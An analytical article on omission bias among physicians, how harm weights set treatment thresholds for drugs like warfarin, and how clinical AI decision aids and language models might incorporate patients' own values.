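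Clinicians sometimes know facts about a patient that justify what may look like mere loyalty. Janhonen and colleagues describe an algorithm that sends a patient home for physical therapy because this seems safe based on the medical record. The patient can't walk even on level ground, and lives in a building with stairs at the entrance and more stairs up to the bedroom. A nurse who knew this would be right to object, and a decision aid that had collected this information would also advise against sending the patient home. When an aid lacks a fact that could change its recommendation, it should withhold the recommendation or refer the case to someone who knows the patient.

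Janhonen and colleagues object mostly to how clinicians may use decision-support software. They worry that busy clinicians will adopt its recommendations without checking them, and that care will become less personal. But they also cite a meta-analysis of more than 100 controlled trials in which computerized decision support improved patients' outcomes.

Loyalty in the strict sense, meaning special concern for someone because she is your patient, does not favor inaction. It can lead a doctor to press her to take a drug she needs, call her when she misses an appointment, or argue with a hospital that plans to discharge her. It gives the doctor a reason to take more care over her decision, but not to weigh harm from acting differently from harm from not acting.

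Clinicians' restraint might help preserve patients' trust. Patients would avoid hospitals if they thought doctors might sacrifice them for their organs, and they may also be uneasy with a doctor who talks about them as numbers in a calculation. Myers and Everett (2025) tested a similar idea in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*. In their first study, 1,008 people in the UK read moral dilemmas and then rated human or AI advisers who either recommended killing one person to save several or refused to.

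Myers and Everett found that people trusted AI advisers less than human advisers who gave the same advice. People also trusted advisers less for recommending a killing that was the means of saving others, such as smothering a crying baby so that soldiers won't find a group in hiding. They trusted advisers more for recommending an action that caused a death as a side effect, such as diverting poisonous gas away from six patients and toward one man, largely because most people agreed with diverting the gas. When Myers and Everett controlled for whether people agreed with the advice, people trusted the advisers who refused to recommend the sacrifice somewhat more in both kinds of dilemma.

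This is decent evidence that people distrust anyone who will kill for the greater good, but it has little bearing on warfarin, because a doctor who weighs one woman's own risks and benefits isn't trading her life for anyone else's. If a bleed would make her lose trust in her doctor and stop taking her other medicines, that harm belongs in H. Raising H from 2 to 2.5 to include it would move the threshold from 0.20 to 0.24, equivalent to a harm weight of 1.25. An untreated stroke may also destroy trust, and that belongs in B.

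The remaining part of the argument from relationships applies to people rather than software. A doctor can stay with a patient after a treatment goes wrong, answer to her family, and keep a promise to call her. Software can remind the doctor to call the patient, but sending a reminder isn't the same as keeping a promise.

### Regret

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a truck driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We expect him to feel much worse than a bystander would, and we would think less of him if he didn't. Many people expect the same of a doctor whose prescription causes a fatal bleed. If such regret is part of taking responsibility, training doctors out of it may make them worse doctors.

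In *How Should We Understand Regret as a Moral Psychological Experience* (AMA Journal of Ethics, 2025), Spaulding and Fischkoff discuss regret among surgeons, who can't easily separate themselves from what happens to their patients because they injure patients in order to heal them. In a study they cite, 18 percent of surgeons interviewed about a patient's death said that, looking back, they would have managed the patient differently. A surgeon whose patient has a complication may have to explain his part in it to colleagues at a conference. Spaulding and Fischkoff call regret constructive when it leads surgeons to reflect, improve their technique or communicate better with patients.

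Past a certain point, self-blame becomes destructive, and a surgeon may lose confidence, withdraw from his patients or become overly conservative. Spaulding and Fischkoff suggest that the effect on his later decisions depends on what he regrets. After an operation that ended badly, he may be more likely to withhold surgery from the next similar patient. After a death that followed a decision not to operate, he may insist on operating even when the evidence is against it. The next patient's treatment then depends partly on what happened to the last one, which is a poor basis for setting a treatment threshold.

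Regret helps mostly after a bad outcome, and it can help without leading surgeons to treat fewer people. Spaulding and Fischkoff cite another study that found surgeons' regret came mainly from nontechnical aspects of care rather than technical errors, so they recommend better hand-offs between teams and better communication. A surgeon can make these improvements and still operate on the same people, just as a doctor can grieve over a bleed, explain it to the woman's daughter, and prescribe the drug to the next patient who needs it.

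Sometimes a shaken surgeon is right to hold back, because he would operate badly that day. But his patient then needs a different surgeon, and the first surgeon's state is a poor reason for an AI aid to advise against the operation. A system trained on his records might copy his caution without the reflection that made his regret valuable. Regret is a reason to keep a person answerable for the decision, but Janhonen and colleagues point out that this becomes difficult when clinicians accept recommendations they cannot realistically assess.

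### Whether a less biased model is a better one

Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) defend human tendencies more generally in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*. Language models pick up people's cognitive biases from text, and developers have begun trying to remove these biases. Dentella and colleagues think the developers assume, without much argument, that the biases do people no good and that a model without them would be neutral.

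Dentella and colleagues dispute the first assumption by arguing that biases often help people reach satisfactory decisions. People prefer a treatment with a 90 percent survival rate to one with a 10 percent death rate, although the two are identical. The paper suggests that a physician who knows both wordings may choose one to give a patient some hope. Dentella and colleagues dispute the second assumption with the example of a self-driving car that will hit three pedestrians if it goes straight and one if it turns. A car with a bias toward inaction keeps going. Neither course is neutral, so anyone who corrects the bias has to decide what the car should do instead. They add that people already trust automated systems too much, and may trust one even more if they think someone has removed its biases.

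No setting is neutral. A harm weight of 1 is as much a choice as a weight of 2, and a company that sells an aid with either should be able to defend it. But this is no reason to prefer 2. The example of the car that keeps going is weak support for leaving the bias alone, because the car kills two more people than it needs to. A physician who chooses words to comfort a patient does so deliberately, whereas a model that has learned a preference for inaction may apply it to everyone without anybody having chosen it.

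Dentella and colleagues also concede that a bias can be useful in one context and harmful in another, and one of the two policies they consider is to keep a bias only where it performs well. Leaving things alone probably serves people well when they don't understand a situation and have no time to learn more. But a doctor deciding about a blood thinner usually has trial results, a risk score and at least a few days. Anyone who wants to keep the habit in an aid for that decision needs evidence that it helps those patients, not just that it is useful elsewhere. Even with good data on strokes and bleeds, someone must decide how many bleeds are worth accepting to prevent one stroke before judging whether the habit helps.

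## The case for letting the patient's values decide

Suppose two women have the same risk of stroke and would run the same risk of bleeding on warfarin. One nursed her husband for years after his stroke and would put up with almost anything to avoid one herself. The other watched her brother die of a stomach bleed. An aid with a fixed harm weight gives both women the same advice, whether the weight is 1 or 2. On the third view, the patient and her doctor should choose the weight, not the designers. The aid should estimate the risks, show the weight it is using, and let them change it.

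Baron's argument is compatible with letting the patient's values decide, because he makes an exception for patients who mind harm from treatment more than equal harm from disease, and the only way to identify them is to ask. Even a patient who minds both equally (a harm weight of 1) has to decide how bad a bleed is compared with a stroke.

### Whose values the software already has

*Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) starts from decision analysis, which separates the probability of an outcome from its utility, a number for how good or bad the outcome is for someone. Researchers can estimate the probability from data, but the utility has to come from a person, and the people involved may disagree.

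Yu and colleagues give the example of a 14-year-old boy who has always been near the 10th percentile for height and has no known growth disorder. A specialist may think two years of daily growth hormone injections, with rare side effects, are too much for little or no extra height. The boy may think even 2 centimeters would be worth it, and his insurer may have another view. When Yu and colleagues told GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, to act as the boy's physician, his insurer or his parents, its assessment of the case changed with the role.

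A model also has a default for when nobody specifies a role. This default comes partly from the people who rated the model's answers during fine-tuning. For InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, the raters were about 40 contractors. There is no particular reason to think raters would weigh injections or bleeds as a given patient does. Yet *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) found that models' decisions are very consistent even in cases that divide physicians, so the raters' influence could reach many patients.

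*Computer knows best?* (2019) makes a similar complaint about IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments by how long patients survived free of disease. A patient who cared more about staying out of the hospital could only react to a list already ranked by someone else's priorities. The article warns that fixed and hidden values could bring back paternalism, but it also argues that well-designed software could help doctors and patients decide together.

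Isaac Kohane, one of Yu's co-authors, led the group that wrote *The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI* (NEJM AI, 2026). The article proposes a label showing whether a tool favors, for example, saving money, patient autonomy or aggressive treatment, according to the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels*, a summary of the article, describes a 60-year-old man with back pain. A system shaped by a hospital that charges for each service recommends an MRI, while one tuned by an insurer recommends waiting and trying physical therapy. Doctors could defend either recommendation, so the man can't tell that money influenced it.

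In a harder case, a young woman hospitalized with anorexia refuses food supplements, and her doctors must decide whether to place a feeding tube against her will. Clinicians were divided, with 47 percent prioritizing her autonomy and 53 percent prioritizing the prevention of imminent harm. Fourteen language models also disagreed with each other. The label would show how a system handles a large set of such cases and whether it tends to side with patients, clinicians or insurers.

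Labels would help a hospital choose between products, but they would do less for the woman deciding about warfarin. She could learn from a label that an aid is cautious, but the label wouldn't let her change the aid's advice. Her preferences may differ from those of most patients, so she needs an aid that she can adjust.

### How many bleeds a stroke is worth

In *Differences between perspectives of physicians and patients on anticoagulation* (2001), Devereaux, Anderson and colleagues asked doctors and patients to make the trade-off directly. They interviewed 63 physicians in Nova Scotia who treated atrial fibrillation, and 61 patients at high risk of developing it because of heart failure or a past heart attack. The patients had never had atrial fibrillation or taken warfarin, so they had no earlier decision about the drug to defend.

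The interviewers explained that, without treatment, 12 of 100 people would have a stroke over two years and 3 would have a severe bleed. Warfarin would cut the strokes to 4. They then alternated between high and low numbers of extra bleeds until they found the most that each participant would accept. Patients would accept an average of 17.4 extra bleeds to prevent the 8 strokes, while physicians would accept 10.3.

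Another question was how many strokes warfarin would have to prevent to be worthwhile if it caused 2 extra bleeds. Patients required 1.8 on average and physicians 2.5. Preventing one stroke was enough for 74 percent of patients but only 38 percent of physicians.

The answers about bleeds imply one treatment threshold for physicians and another for patients. The average physician would accept at most 10.3 bleeds to prevent 8 strokes, which makes each bleed count as 8/10.3, or 0.78, of a stroke. The average patient would accept 17.4, which makes each bleed count as 8/17.4, or 0.46, of a stroke. These values take the place of the harm weight in the earlier formula for preventive drugs. Warfarin prevented two thirds of the strokes in this question, so with 2 extra bleeds per 100 people the average physician's threshold is (0.78 × 0.02)/0.67, or 2.3 percent. The table gives both thresholds for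 this usual bleeding risk and for a patient who bleeds much more easily.

| | Average physician | Average patient |
|---|---|---|
| Extra bleeds accepted to prevent 8 strokes | 10.3 | 17.4 |
| Value of one bleed, in strokes | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Two-year threshold if warfarin adds 2 bleeds per 100 | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Two-year threshold if warfarin adds 14 bleeds per 100 | 16% | 10% |

With 2 extra bleeds, the average physician and the average patient would both choose warfarin, because both thresholds are far below the 12 percent stroke risk in the interviews. With 14 extra bleeds, the average physician would withhold warfarin, though the average patient would take it.

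Differences between individuals were much larger. In both groups, answers ranged from 1 extra bleed to 22, the most that the interviewers offered. If treatment causes 2 extra bleeds per 100 people, a doctor who would accept only 1 would treat only patients whose risk is above 24 percent, and so would not treat a patient with a 12 percent risk. A doctor who would accept 22 would treat anyone above about 1 percent. Which doctor a woman sees may therefore matter more than how cautious doctors are on average. An aid that used the average patient's answer would also give many patients the wrong advice.

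The comparison between the groups has some weaknesses. One interviewer saw all the physicians and another saw all the patients. In a commentary published with the study, Tom Fahey pointed out that the patients had longer interviews and had never had a stroke or a bleed from warfarin. People who have bled on warfarin report a lower quality of life and might accept fewer bleeds. But 57 percent of patients accepted the maximum of 22 bleeds, so the true average may be higher than 17.4.

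The interviews also can't show that the physicians had omission bias, because the physicians may have thought bleeds were worse than strokes regardless of the cause. But the interviewers described a typical major bleed as a nonfatal one in the stomach or gut, which many people would consider less bad than a stroke, whatever caused it.

Later research supports the general finding. *Values and preferences for oral antithrombotic therapy in patients with atrial fibrillation* (2015) found that preferences vary widely among both patients and physicians, and concluded that the two groups will often disagree. In *Japanese Patients’ and Physicians’ Preferences for Anticoagulant Use in Atrial Fibrillation*, patients considered a disabling stroke 2.6 times as important as a major bleed outside the skull, and physicians had different preferences. The Nova Scotia patients' answers imply a similar ratio,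 about 2.2 bleeds to a stroke.

### What an adjustable aid would do

An adjustable aid would first estimate a patient's risks with and without the drug. The patient would then say how she weighs the outcomes, and the aid would convert her answer into a threshold and compare it with her risk. Finally, it would show her how much her answer would have to change to change the advice.

Suppose that for every 100 women like her, warfarin would prevent 8 strokes and cause 2 bleeds. She should take it unless she thinks a bleed is more than 4 times as bad as a stroke, and a doctor can check that in a minute. If warfarin would instead cause 14 bleeds, she should decline it if she thinks a bleed is more than 0.57 times (8/14) as bad as a stroke. Her answer could then easily decide the matter, so her doctor should discuss it with her properly.

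Yu and colleagues describe several ways to get such answers. In the standard gamble, a patient chooses between living for some years in poor health and a gamble with probability p of living those years in normal health and probability 1 − p of dying. The interviewer varies p until she has no preference. If the poor health is life after a disabling stroke and she has no preference at p = 0.7, that life has a utility of 0.7, which is 0.3 lower than in normal health. In the time trade-off, the interviewer asks how much time in good health she would consider equal to a longer time in poor health.

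These questions measure how bad an outcome is for the patient, not whether she minds causing it. An aid should ask separately whether a bleed would be worse for her if the drug caused it. Suppose she counts a bleed as 0.46 of a stroke, but twice that if the drug causes it, which gives a harm weight of 2. With 14 extra bleeds, this weight raises the stroke risk at which the aid would advise warfarin from 10 percent to 19 percent. If her stroke risk is 12 percent, the advice changes from taking warfarin to not taking it. If she has no opinion about the cause, the harm weight stays at 1.

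Software that reads scans could use the same method. Some patients would rather have an unnecessary procedure than risk missing a serious condition, and others would not. Stanford HAI reports that the ethicist Kathleen Creel and her co-authors want AI to put the patient's values first in these decisions. For a mammogram, this could mean changing the probability of cancer at which the software recommends a biopsy.

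### Telling a language model what the patient wants

With a language model, the adjustment looks simple because a doctor can type in what the patient cares about. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026), Basu tested how much this changes the advice by giving two cases to GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 in February 2026. One patient was on chemotherapy and had no primary care, and the other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder.

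Basu added a statement from the patient to each case, such as "I prefer the safest option even if potential benefit is smaller." The twelve statements included two opposite ones on each of six subjects: risk, quality versus length of life, cost, the burden of treatment, natural remedies, and how much say the patient wanted in the decision. A thirteenth version of each case gave no preferences. The models recommended a treatment and rated how aggressive it was from 1 to 5.

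When the patient stated no preferences, the average rating was 3.5 for GPT-5.2, 3 for DeepSeek, and 2 for Claude and Gemini. A patient who says nothing may get more or less aggressive treatment depending on which model her doctor uses. Stated preferences changed the ratings by an average of 0.5 points for Gemini, 1.1 for DeepSeek, and amounts in between for the other two models. These changes are 13 to 27 percent of the largest possible change, although Basu also gives a figure of 3 to 7 percent, which doesn't fit the rest of the data.

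Every response from the four models mentioned the patient's values, even when the rating didn't change. A doctor therefore can't take such a mention as a sign that the patient's wishes affected the advice.

Basu had predicted which way the ratings would change for eight of the statements. DeepSeek's ratings moved in the predicted direction on all eight, GPT-5.2's and Claude's on six, and Gemini's on five. Claude's and Gemini's ratings for the rest of the eight stayed the same.

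The averages make the models look less responsive than they were. They include four statements that Basu didn't expect to change how aggressive the treatment was, and a model that starts at 2 can fall by only 1 point. The models responded a good deal to the patient's attitude to risk, the subject closest to the harm weight. When the patient was willing to take more risk, Claude's and Gemini's scores rose from 2 to 4, and DeepSeek's rose from 3 to 4.

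Basu then tried six changes to the instructions, using only GPT-5.2 and the patient with chest discomfort:

- Scoring each treatment on several criteria, or reporting the model's default leanings first, raised the number of moves in the predicted direction from four of eight to five. The average move grew from 0.67 points to 0.92.
- Describing what the advice would be for a patient with opposite values, or giving the model worked examples, increased the average move equally but did not improve its direction.
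- Listing the patient's values before making a recommendation reduced the average move slightly.
- Having the model review its advice as an ethics auditor changed nothing, but Basu never used the review to revise the advice.

None of these differences was statistically significant, and one more correct move in a single case is weak evidence for any prompt. The study was a pilot with two cases and one run of each version. The models rated their own advice, and no clinicians checked the ratings. Still, *VITAL* (2025), a set of test questions about health topics on which people's values differ, also gave some evidence that current training methods represent those differences poorly.

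A safer design would use a language model for the conversation and a simple formula to calculate the threshold. The model could explain the risks, ask the woman how she weighs them, and enter her answer in the formula. Her answer would change the threshold by a known amount, and her doctor could check the result.

### Whether patients' answers can carry the decision

Patients show omission bias too. Ritov and Baron's subjects were reluctant to vaccinate their own imagined children, so an aid that only recorded what patients say might replace the doctor's bias with the patient's. Asking about outcomes and causes separately helps. If a woman thinks a bleed is half as bad as a stroke but refuses a drug that prevents 8 strokes and causes 2 bleeds, the aid can show her that the two answers are inconsistent.

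The patient may then realize she misunderstood the numbers, or she may explain that she would find it harder to live with a bleed she had brought on herself by taking a pill. She is entitled to act on that feeling because she will bear the consequences, but her values can't determine how much weight to give harms to other people, such as antibiotic resistance.

Patients' answers also depend on how the question is asked. In the Nova Scotia interviews, patients' answers about bleeds implied that a bleed was 0.46 times as bad as a stroke. But when the same patients said how many strokes warfarin must prevent, they accepted 2 extra bleeds to prevent 1.8 strokes, which implies that a bleed was 0.9 times as bad. Part of the gap may be due to the interview's limits, which ruled out answers below one stroke or above 22 bleeds. Devereaux and colleagues also cite a study in which patients who weren't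 taking warfarin required more benefit from it than patients who were, and another in which two methods of measuring preferences led to different recommendations.

An aid can't remove this problem, but it can check whether the problem affects the advice. If the advice changes only when a bleed is worse than 4 strokes, the aid should recommend warfarin at both 0.46 and 0.9. If the advice changes at 0.57, the two numbers lead to opposite advice, and the aid should report that the decision is close rather than treat either number as the woman's true preference.

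A more practical objection is that asking patients about their values takes time. The Nova Scotia interviews averaged 64 minutes, including consent and a cognitive test, and a patient in an emergency may not be able to speak. Yu and colleagues note that researchers often survey a sample of the population instead, but an average may not fit the individual. Harvard Medical School's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* describes Kohane's Human Values Project, which is testing whether developers can adjust models to the clinical values of different places, such as rural India and American cities. Local defaults would probably be better than one default for everyone, though answers within Nova Scotia alone ranged from 1 bleed to 22.

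Doctors already have to choose for patients who can't answer, and some no doubt use their own weights. A better default would be the typical answer of well-informed patients in the same situation, with a harm weight of 1, shown to the family so they can object. For many foreseeable decisions, a clinic could ask patients beforehand and let them change their answers later.

Some patients would rather have the doctor decide. One of Basu's statements came from a patient who trusted the doctor's judgment and wanted the options kept simple. Her doctor can spare her the calculation and still ask whether a stroke or a bleed frightens her more. If she doesn't want to answer that either, he can use the default. What he would choose for himself is a poor guide, since doctors may choose differently for themselves than for their patients.

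## How strong the preference for inaction is among physicians

The arguments for correcting doctors' restraint and for keeping it both depend on the premise that doctors lean toward inaction. Research on this tendency began with lay people deciding about vaccines. The studies of doctors came later, are mostly small, and have mixed results.

### The vaccination dispute

In Ritov and Baron's 1990 experiment, the reluctant subjects accepted, on average, at most 5 vaccine deaths in 10,000, half the number that flu would cause. Baron and Ritov (1994), in *Reference points and omission bias*, report that some subjects would accept no risk from the vaccine, so no finite harm weight can describe their choices.

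Two variations suggest why people were reluctant to vaccinate. Their reluctance fell sharply when they learned that the children the vaccine would kill would have died of flu anyway. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (reprinted in 2000), Ritov and Baron also report that it grew when only some children were vulnerable to the vaccine, even though no test could identify them and the overall risk stayed the same. It did not grow when only some children were vulnerable to the flu. Doctors often face a risk like the vaccine's when they prescribe blood thinners, because some patients bleed easily for reasons nobody can detect beforehand.

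Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, questioned whether people are generally reluctant to vaccinate and whether such reluctance would be a bias. They asked 103 students and 192 other adults to choose between a vaccine and a disease that were equally risky. Someone who weighs both harms equally should have no preference, while someone with omission bias should refuse the vaccine. A clear majority of both groups chose to vaccinate. In follow-up studies, few people mentioned acting or not acting when they explained their choices. Their intentions depended more on which outcome they expected to regret, and for some that was a reason to vaccinate.

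Connolly and Reb also concluded that the earlier measures could make it look as if most people opposed vaccination when they didn't. Jiménez, Mesoudi and Tehrani (2020), in *No evidence that omission and confirmation biases affect the perception and recall*, describe the original questions, which asked subjects to consider vaccine risks from 0 to 10 in 10,000. An unbiased subject should accept any risk up to 9 or 10, the top of the range, so confusion or carelessness could only lower the answer, which would look like omission bias. A subject with an action bias had no way to show it.

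Connolly and Reb's result also has a weakness. Most people are used to the idea that responsible parents vaccinate, and subjects may have applied it to an imaginary disease. Although a majority favored vaccination, some subjects may still have minded causing harm.

Baron and Ritov answered in 2004 with new data. Using methods they considered appropriate, they again found omission bias. They also found a preference for whatever is normal, but it was too small to explain the omission bias. They conceded that some people show action bias. Their data also suggested that people object mostly to causing harm directly, rather than to acting. A blood thinner can cause a bleed directly, so a doctor who thinks this way would still hesitate to prescribe it. The same doctor might worry less about an antibiotic, which does part of its harm indirectly by helping resistant bacteria spread.

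They also argued that the bias matters even if only a substantial minority of people have it. An older experiment by Spranca and colleagues found such a minority. In its scenario, John, a tennis player, knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a restaurant's salad dressing. In one ending he recommends the dressing, and in another he keeps quiet while the opponent orders it himself. Of 33 subjects, 10 thought John behaved worse when he recommended it, and nobody thought he behaved worse by keeping quiet. The average showed a bias although most subjects had none. If doctors are similar, the two sides of the dispute may both be right, but other doctors' good judgment doesn't help a patient whose own doctor has the bias.

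*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), a meta-analysis, pooled 21 samples and found a moderate omission bias of 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. Some tests suggested that studies without an effect had gone unpublished. The bias was also weaker for decisions, which determine whether patients get treatment, than for judgments of blame and morality. People may condemn a harmful act more strongly than they avoid it.

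Jiménez and colleagues found no sign that people think the harm itself is worse when a vaccine causes it. They asked 202 women to imagine that their one-year-old had symptoms such as vomiting and wheezing, caused by either a vaccine or the disease it prevents. The women rated the symptoms as about equally severe in both cases and remembered them equally well. But Jiménez and colleagues cite several studies in which people's answers to hypothetical vaccine questions predicted whether they actually vaccinated, so the reluctance is probably real for some people, whatever flaws the scale has.

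### Specialists with the option of doing nothing

Doctors have training and experience that parents lack, so they might be less prone to omission bias. Aberegg, Haponik and Terry (2005), in *Omission bias and decision making in pulmonary and critical care medicine*, mailed a survey to 500 randomly chosen lung specialists and got 125 replies. The survey asked for opinions about what matters in medical decisions and included three cases, each in two versions. The patient was the same in both, but in one version the doctor could preserve the status quo by doing nothing.

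For a patient with a possible clot in the lungs, 71 percent of doctors chose a worse plan when they had the option of doing nothing, compared with 53 percent when they didn't. For septic shock, a collapse of blood pressure caused by infection, the figures were 50 and 29 percent. In the third case, about tube feeding and a hypothetical clinical trial, the option made no significant difference (54 compared with 50 percent).

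These effects are large but imprecisely estimated. With about 60 doctors per version, the true increase could plausibly be from 1 to 35 points in the clot case and from 4 to 38 points in the septic shock case. Testing three cases also made a chance finding more likely. Under the usual stricter standard for three comparisons, the clot result (p = 0.048) would fail and the septic shock result (p = 0.016) would only just pass.

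Many doctors chose the worse plan even when doing nothing was not an option. This suggests that about three quarters of the mistakes in the clot case (53 of 71) and nearly 60 percent in the septic shock case would have happened without omission bias, perhaps because doctors lacked some knowledge or disagreed about the right plan. An aid that completely removed omission bias would leave most of these mistakes uncorrected.

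The increases can't be converted into a harm weight, because they measure how many doctors changed their choice, not how much extra harm those doctors would tolerate. The survey also can't separate omission bias from status quo bias, because doing nothing always preserved the status quo.

Aberegg's later work helps a little with this, because it found physicians more willing to abandon harmful treatments than to adopt beneficial ones. Doctors who simply disliked change would be slow to do both. A harm weight above 1 would produce this pattern, because harm that a treatment causes would then count for more than equal harm that it prevents. However, a reasonable distrust of new treatments would also produce it.

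A similar test in Brazil gave the opposite result. Ramos, Ranzani and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of nonclinical factors on intensive care unit admission decisions*, asked 125 intensive care physicians who should get the last free bed. Some learned that the hospital had already reserved it for a patient without symptoms who was due for planned surgery on an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. They could leave the reservation in place or cancel it and give the bed to one of two urgent patients. The other physicians had no reservation and had to choose between the surgical patient and one urgent patient.

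A doctor with omission bias would leave the reservation alone, but only 3 of 68 did. When doctors had to choose actively, 11 of 57 gave the bed to the surgical patient. The comparison is imperfect because the two versions differed in the number of urgent patients as well as the default, and doctors made only 14 mistakes in total. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a strong preference for inaction among these doctors.

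### One drug or two

Doctors might also stick with the existing plan because a choice has become difficult. Redelmeier and Shafir (1995), in *Medical decision making in situations that offer multiple alternatives*, tested this with a mailed survey that 287 family physicians in Ontario answered. One case described a patient with hip arthritis whose doctor planned to refer him to a surgeon and could also start a new drug. In this case, 72 percent of physicians chose to start a drug when one was available, but only 53 percent did when there were two. Apparently some couldn't decide between the drugs and prescribed neither. Neurologists and neurosurgeons choosing patients for artery surgery showed a similar effect, as did legislators deciding on hospital closures.

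Redelmeier and Shafir cautioned that such psychological factors are "often mild and by no means rampant in medical decisions", according to the Stanford University News Service. Other researchers have had trouble reproducing their finding. In *Human decision-making in medicine*, Roswarski repeated the arthritis case with 190 physicians and found no difference between offering one drug and offering two.

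In a randomized trial of 402 American physicians, Altinger, Maher and colleagues found the reverse (*Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, 2025). They updated the arthritis case and added one in which a patient with back pain asks for three more days of the opioid oxycodone. When the doctor starts to order it, an alert suggests an anti-inflammatory drug instead. The table shows how many doctors chose a suggested drug.

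| Case | One drug suggested | Two or more suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Hip arthritis, Redelmeier and Shafir | 72% | 53% |
| Hip arthritis, Altinger and colleagues | 57.5% | 67.8% |
| Back pain, Altinger and colleagues | 30.5% | 56.4% |

Random picking, which would make doctors avoid the opioid more often as the list grew, is a poor explanation for these numbers. A doctor who picked at random would avoid the opioid half the time with one alternative, two thirds with two, and 80 percent with four, but the actual shares with two, three and four alternatives were 55, 59 and 55 percent. Altinger and colleagues suggest that doctors may have grouped the anti-inflammatory drugs together and read the longer list as an implicit recommendation.

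The researchers conclude that doctors showed no status quo bias when they had several alternatives. This is good evidence against the 1995 result, but it doesn't show that doctors are indifferent to the status quo, because the trial varied the number of alternatives and never reversed the default. With one alternative, about 70 percent of doctors stayed with the opioid. Nobody knows how many would have chosen it if the patient had been taking the anti-inflammatory drug and the alert had suggested the opioid.

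The existing plan in both cases was also an active one, a referral for surgery or an opioid prescription. Doctors who kept to it were still acting, so the trial has little bearing on omission bias. In practice, more doctors may change their plan when an alert lists two good alternatives than when it lists one, and a third or fourth seems to add nothing.

### Doctors who lean toward treating

Some studies have instead found a bias toward action. In *Do physicians have a bias toward action?* (1991), Ayanian and Berwick asked pediatricians about three common decisions: whether to put tubes in a child's ears, order an X-ray, or refer the child to an emergency room. One group rated how likely they were to act in each case. Other doctors then received only the cases in which the first group was least likely to act.

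The new doctors were more inclined to act, clearly for ear tubes (p = 0.004) and less clearly for X-rays (p = 0.076). Some of this could be regression to the mean, since cases that happen to get the lowest ratings from one group will usually get somewhat higher ones from another. But regression to the mean should also have led the new doctors to give the highest-rated cases lower ratings, and they didn't. A pediatrician who sees mostly children with minor complaints may therefore treat some who don't need it.

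Researchers who study surgery usually call action bias "commission bias." In *Cognitive Biases and Heuristics in Surgical Settings*, Aylmore, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reviewed 21 studies, three of which identified it. In 655 general surgery cases with complications, commission bias was over 20 percent more common among severely harmed patients than among those with minor harm. Omission bias was not significantly linked to severe harm in those cases. In a separate study of 736 cases, both biases were associated with errors in managing patients.

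This doesn't mean that overtreatment is more common than undertreatment in surgery. Records of surgical complications are more likely to include unnecessary operations than patients whom a surgeon wrongly declined to operate on. Knowing that a patient was badly hurt also makes it easier to conclude that the surgeon did too much. Aylmore and colleagues consider the evidence on biases in surgery low quality.

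Their review does show that cautious doctors do not always prefer inaction. In a survey of 1,769 general surgeons, those who disliked risk were less likely to recommend an operation for the same condition. But after removing part of the bowel, surgeons who dislike risk are more likely to create a stoma, an opening in the abdomen that diverts waste while the bowel heals. An aid that learned "caution" from surgeons would therefore recommend fewer operations in the first situation and an additional procedure in the second.

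The Brazilian physicians also leaned toward action when they decided whether to admit patients to intensive care. They admitted nearly every patient experts thought should be admitted. But 42 percent also admitted a patient experts thought they should refuse, and in another scenario with two such patients, 59 percent made a wrong admission. Having more free beds made doctors more likely to admit the patient in the single-patient case. Among doctors who also faced distracting videos and a timer, 18 of 29 admitted that patient when three beds were free, compared with 4 of 28 when only one was left.

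### Answers on paper

Nearly all of these results come from vignettes, which are short written cases with no real patient or family present. *Enhancing therapeutic reasoning*, a 2024 article on teaching doctors to prescribe, notes that some biases have appeared only in studies of hypothetical cases. But *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use*, a study protocol, cites evidence that doctors generally make the same decisions on paper as they do with actors playing patients who have the same problem.

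It is hard to guess whether vignettes understate or overstate doctors' preference for inaction. If doctors hold back because they dread causing harm, vignettes should understate it, since no patient can be harmed. But in practice doctors can also ask a colleague, look up a guideline or wait for another test result, and any of these might weaken a bias that appears when they answer alone from half a page of text.

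Observing doctors at work would help, but there is little such research on omission bias, and some of it uses the term loosely. The 2025 review *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* found only three articles that reported it, including the case report on the 15-year-old boy. *Cognitive biases in nursing students' clinical decision-making*, a study of students in realistic simulations, defines omission bias as failing to act on something they had identified. By that definition, it made up 10 percent of the biases the researchers observed. But the definition would also cover a student who noticed falling blood pressure and forgot to respond, which is an error of omission but not necessarily omission bias.

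Only a quarter of Aberegg's lung specialists replied, compared with 77 percent of the Ontario family physicians and about 50 percent in a typical survey of doctors. Because Aberegg and colleagues assigned the two versions at random, nonresponse can't easily explain why doctors made more mistakes on one version than the other. But the doctors who didn't reply could well have a different overall rate of mistakes, and perhaps a weaker or stronger bias, so 71 percent isn't a reliable estimate of the share of American lung specialists who would mishandle a possible clot.

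The "correct" answers are also open to dispute. When half of specialists choose a plan that the researchers call worse, the specialists may know something the researchers left out. This problem matters less for Aberegg's comparison. If a doctor's choice changes with the default while the patient stays the same, at least one of the choices needs a better justification, whichever plan is right.

It matters more for the Brazilian admissions, where eight physicians set the standard and more than 80 percent of them had to agree about a patient when beds were scarce. That standard is a questionable basis for calling an admission inappropriate when three beds are free, because the patient might gain a little and nobody else would lose a place. Altinger and colleagues avoided the problem by telling doctors that there was no single right answer, so their trial can't show which doctors chose badly.

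### Where doctors hold back and where they act

The signs of restraint are clearest when the treatment itself can do serious harm that everyone will trace to the doctor. *How are treatment decisions for myocardial infarction made* drew on interviews with 32 clinicians and 14 patients at four British hospitals. Patients with kidney disease are less likely than others to get protective drugs or procedures after a heart attack, and most of the large trials excluded them, so their doctors have little evidence to guide treatment. Clinicians without kidney training especially feared causing a patient to need dialysis.

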